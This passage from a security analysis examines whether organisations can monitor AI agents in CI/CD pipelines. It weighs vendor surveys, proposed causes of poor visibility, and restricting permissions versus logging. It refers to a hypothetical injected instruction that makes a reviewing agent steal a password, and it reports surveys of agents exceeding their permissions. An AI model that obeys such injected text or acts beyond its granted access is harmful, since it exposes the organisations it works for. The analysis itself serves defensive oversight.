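| Akto | 2025 | More than 100 | Agent security |
| NeuralTrust | August and September 2025 | 164 | Agent security |
| BlueFlag | Not stated | Not stated | Security for developer identities |
| VentureBeat, first three waves | January to March 2026 | 108 | No security product |

Token and Zenity each paid for one of the two Cloud Security Alliance surveys and helped to write its questions. The Alliance did the analysis itself, which is some protection against a sponsor's influence. Zenity's chief executive said in the announcement that agents routinely exceed their permissions at nine in ten organisations. That figure seems to include every respondent except the 8% who said their agents never do so. In the survey, 53% said they had seen it happen, and some of the others may not have known.

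Differences in definitions can be larger than the effects the surveys are meant to measure. The share of organisations reporting an incident is 88% in Gravitee's survey, 65% in Token's, 47% in Zenity's and 19.5% in NeuralTrust's. Gravitee's figure includes suspected incidents, whereas NeuralTrust asked whether the organisation had experienced one. NeuralTrust also ran its survey earlier, and 46% of its respondents hadn't started to adopt agents. If all the incidents occurred at the other 54%, the rate among adopters would be about 36%, still far below Gravitee's.

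Confidence is another weak measure of visibility. *Report Connects AI Security Confidence, Likelihood of Breach* summarises a survey by FusionAuth, an identity-software company, which found that the organisations that felt most prepared were hit hardest. FusionAuth presents this as a crisis of overconfidence, but good records could also explain it, because a company that keeps them will notice more incidents and may feel better prepared. The survey can't separate these explanations.

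### Pipelines are missing from the questions

A few surveys come close to the subject. In the Token survey, 51% of respondents said that unknown agents had appeared in internal automation or scripting environments, and 40% named developer-created workflows. Either group could include pipelines as well as scripts on somebody's laptop. Delinea's *2026 Identity Security Report* (2026) lists CI/CD among the places where organisations still have gaps in discovering identities, but finding a pipeline's service account doesn't reveal what an agent did with it.

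The Palo Alto Networks survey is more relevant, as it found agents acting in development pipelines at 99% of organisations. Help Net Security reported in its headline on the survey that 40% of organisations struggle to retrace agents' actions. That is a minority, and the headline's wording covers agents in general, not just those in pipelines. JetBrains asked specifically about AI in pipelines, but its figures cover use, not monitoring.

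The claim that most organisations can't see what their pipeline agents do is therefore an inference, and it applies only to organisations that have such agents. Most of JetBrains' respondents used no AI in their pipelines, so counting their companies as lacking visibility would overstate the problem.

Product defaults support the inference better than the surveys do. To see the theft in the invented job clearly, the SOC needs the agent's full commands, the cloud provider's record of file reads, a run identifier in the cloud session's name and a sensor on the runner. Somebody has to set up each of these. If 80% of companies with pipeline agents had set up each one, and the four choices were independent, only 41% would have all four. For half of the companies to have all four, about 84% would need to have set up each one.

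A careful company is likely to make several of these changes, so they are probably not independent, and the true share could be higher than this calculation gives. It can't exceed the share of companies that made the least common change. None of the surveys measured how many companies made any of the changes, but 80% seems generous for a setting as obscure as the session name.

Most organisations with pipeline agents therefore probably lack full visibility, where actions are recorded, attributed and delivered on time, though nobody can responsibly put a percentage on it. The evidence that most lack even partial visibility is much weaker, because many SOCs probably receive some record of a pipeline agent's work, such as the code platform's audit log, even if they couldn't use it to reconstruct a run.

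Pipelines may also be easier to monitor than other places where agents work, because the platform records every run and the workflow file is in a repository that the company can search. An agent in an employee's browser leaves no such record or file, so surveys that group browser agents with pipeline agents could understate what companies can see in their pipelines.

### Which causes have evidence

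Vendors and security writers give many reasons for the lack of visibility. For each one, the table separates evidence that the problem exists from evidence that it is widespread.

| Proposed cause | Evidence that it happens | Evidence that it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Agents borrow identities | Product documentation and investigators' accounts | Several surveys |
| Teams adopt agents without approval | Discoveries of unknown agents | Several surveys, mostly outside pipelines |
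| Useful logs are off by default or costly | Product documentation and prices | None on how many companies change the settings |
| Runners vanish | Platform documentation | Normal on hosted runners |
| Record formats are unsettled | Standards documents and products' field names | None on how many SOCs it affects |
| Platform teams own pipelines while the SOC owns alerts | Indirect, from unclear ownership of agents | None |
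| Vulnerability scanners give little signal | Late or missing CVE records | None |

#### Borrowed identities and unapproved agents

The best-supported cause is that agents use borrowed identities, so investigators can't tell which agent was responsible when something goes wrong. VentureBeat reports that 45.6% of teams in Gravitee's survey still use shared API keys for agents. In a later wave of VentureBeat's survey, only about a third of enterprises gave every agent its own limited identity. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 300 security executives, also describes organisations that rely on shared credentials with broad permissions. Okta sells identity software, but a practitioner quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Why 62% of Organizations Still Cannot Scale AI Safely* reports the same problem in his own environment and in conversations with peers.

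BlueFlag's finding that 56% of organisations have autonomous agents with their own identities is compatible with this, because a company can give one agent its own account and let ten others use developers' tokens.

The surveys also consistently show that teams adopt agents without telling the security team. In the Zenity survey, 54% of organisations reported between one and 100 unsanctioned agents, and in Salt's later survey, 32.9% had found an unauthorised, hidden or misconfigured MCP server in the past year. But the SOC may still see some of what an unapproved agent does. If somebody adds one to a pipeline, its cloud requests reach the same log as before, and a sensor already on the runner records its commands. The SOC doesn't receive the agent's own telemetry, because nobody has turned on export for it, and doesn't know that an agent was there. Lack of approval therefore explains missing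 agent records much better than missing cloud records.

#### Log settings, runners and formats

The providers' documentation shows that much of the useful logging is off by default. Cost is a weaker explanation. In the earlier example, a company can log reads of the few buckets its pipelines use for about $900 a year on AWS. VentureBeat found that the share of enterprises with flat budgets for AI security rose from 7.9% in January to 16% in February, but those figures represent only three of 38 respondents and eight of 50. A simpler explanation is that nobody has changed the settings, perhaps because nobody was responsible for doing so, though no survey examined here included a question about this.

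Deleting runners makes investigation harder, but records are lost only if nobody has copied them elsewhere first. Deletion makes the default settings more damaging, but it wouldn't explain much of the lack of visibility at a company that had changed those settings.

Unsettled log formats mainly add work. A SOC with one agent product can write its rules for that product's field names. Formats matter more at a company with several products, or after an upgrade that silently breaks a rule. The dead rules in CardinalOps' study suggest that such faults are common in SIEMs generally, but it is unknown whether they are common in agent monitoring.

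#### Divided ownership and weak signals from scanners

Many security practitioners would recognise the claim that platform teams run the pipelines while the SOC handles the alerts, and that neither sees the whole problem. The same split could easily arise in the invented job. Adding one line to a workflow file would put the run identifier in the cloud session's name, but the analysts who need that line may not be able to edit the file. Developers can add it but may never have had a reason to.

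The published evidence is about a related problem, which is that agents often have no clear owner. In the Zenity survey, only 15% of respondents said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. The Cloud Security Alliance describes investigators who can't tell whether an agent is misbehaving or doing exactly what somebody configured it to do. BriefGlance, in its account of the Akto report, expects companies to formally assign ownership of AI security across application-security and platform-engineering teams in 2026, which suggests that many hadn't done so. None of these sources compares companies where one team has both responsibilities with companies that divide them, so the effect of the division on visibility remains an assertion, though one of the more believable ones.

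BlueFlag claims that code-scanning tools miss many of the risks in software development, but it reports no test of the tools. CVE records for agent flaws are slow to appear and incomplete, which gives the claim some support. Even a perfect scanner wouldn't record what an agent does, because it looks for known weaknesses in code or software versions. Poor scanner results could explain why a company felt no urgency about its pipeline agents, but not why its SIEM has no record of them.

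### Whether routing the records would be enough

Some security engineers would say that this account makes the problem sound harder than it is, because companies already have most of what they need and only have to send it to the SOC. The code platform logs API requests, the cloud provider logs role exchanges, and many agent programs write transcripts.

Salt's later survey supports this argument. In it, 15.7% of respondents said they could reconstruct what an agent did in a day within minutes, and 64.5% said they would need hours or days. If they are right, about four in five companies have the records somewhere, and the difficulty lies in collecting and searching them. CardinalOps' study of working SIEMs also supports it, since those systems already held data on most known attack techniques but couldn't detect most of those techniques.

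But most of Salt's respondents have probably never tried to list every action an agent took, and people who haven't tried tend not to know which records are missing. For the invented job, some records, such as those of file reads, don't exist until somebody changes a setting, so an engineer could send every existing log to the SIEM and still not be able to tell which files left the bucket.

Routing logs to the SIEM also doesn't add identifiers. If several jobs share a cloud key, their entries are as hard to tell apart there as in the cloud provider's log.

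The argument holds for the code platform's audit log and the cloud provider's administrative log, which a company on the right plan can connect to its SIEM with little engineering. It doesn't hold for file reads, processes on the runner or anything done with a shared credential. A company that accepts the argument should start with the logs it already has, then try to reconstruct a real run from them to see what is missing.

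### Watching agents or restricting them

A more serious objection is that companies would do better to limit what agents can do than to pay for monitoring. If the reviewing agent's role can't read the database password, an injected instruction can't make the agent steal it, however poor the logs are. Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password-management company 1Password, makes this case to Help Net Security, saying that agents with narrow permissions and short-lived credentials "simply cannot access what they were never granted". She also says these controls materially reduced attackers' movement between systems when companies adopted them for identity and cloud security, but she gives no figures.

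The hypothetical theft supports her argument, since the password was stolen before the alert arrived. Many permissions could also still be restricted. NHI Management Group's *AI credential leaks and pipeline weakness outpace app security* cites Orca Security's finding that 21.68% of organisations keep overly broad token permissions in their pipelines. Most agent workflows that start on an issue or comment also don't declare the repository token's permissions.

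VentureBeat similarly argues that many enterprises only observe their agents. It divides agent security into observing agents, enforcing limits on them and isolating them so that a failure can't spread. In each of the first three waves of its survey, between 68% and 72% of respondents ranked preventing unauthorised actions as their top priority. Practice seems to lag behind that priority. According to a summary of VentureBeat's *Four of five enterprises that secured AI agent identities...*, 65% of enterprises enforce agents' permissions, but only 18% isolate their high-risk agents and 8% do both.

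Restricting permissions cannot prevent all misuse because, as the Cloud Security Alliance points out, an agent can take an action that its permissions allow but that violates the intent behind them. The reviewing agent needs to post comments, so it can post a secret in one. It sometimes needs the test data, so it can copy all of it. A company could remove both abilities, but the agent could then no longer do its job. When the job requires an ability, the company can discover its misuse only from a record of what the agent did.

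People also make mistakes when they set an agent's limits. Cline's triage agent, for example, had a token that couldn't push code, but the agent shared a cache with the release workflow. When a company overlooks something an agent can reach, its restrictions won't cover it, and records from outside the agent may be the first sign of the mistake.

Monitoring agents and restricting their permissions help each other. To narrow a role's permissions without breaking the job, an engineer has to know what the job uses, and a few weeks of records will provide most of that. Narrow permissions also make the records easier to interpret. If a reviewing agent has no access to secrets, an analyst can treat a single failed request for one as an alarm, whereas a successful request by an agent with broad permissions might be ordinary work.

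Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a Stanford research group on trustworthy AI, told Help Net Security that the field is too young to have large long-term comparisons of incident rates between organisations with specific technical controls and those that rely on broader governance. Koyejo also co-founded a company that sells AI security, and Wang's employer sells credential management, so both have a commercial interest in technical controls.

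The case for restricting agents first is persuasive for short pipeline runs, mainly because detection is so slow. VentureBeat's 90-day plan recommends an inventory, logging and the removal of shared API keys in the first month, and leaves most other limits for later. That order suits agents whose needs are unknown, but a pipeline's workflow file already shows which secrets the job receives. The company running the hypothetical job could remove unnecessary credentials and block unfamiliar servers this week, without waiting for a month of logs.

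An organisation can afford the cheapest records without cutting that work. A session name costs nothing, and logging a few buckets costs less in a year than a day of an incident-response consultant's time. It has to choose only when it considers kernel sensors on every runner, full ingestion into a SIEM and analysts on duty through the night. Those are hard to justify for an agent that can only label issues, but much easier for one that publishes releases, because its normal permissions already allow serious damage.
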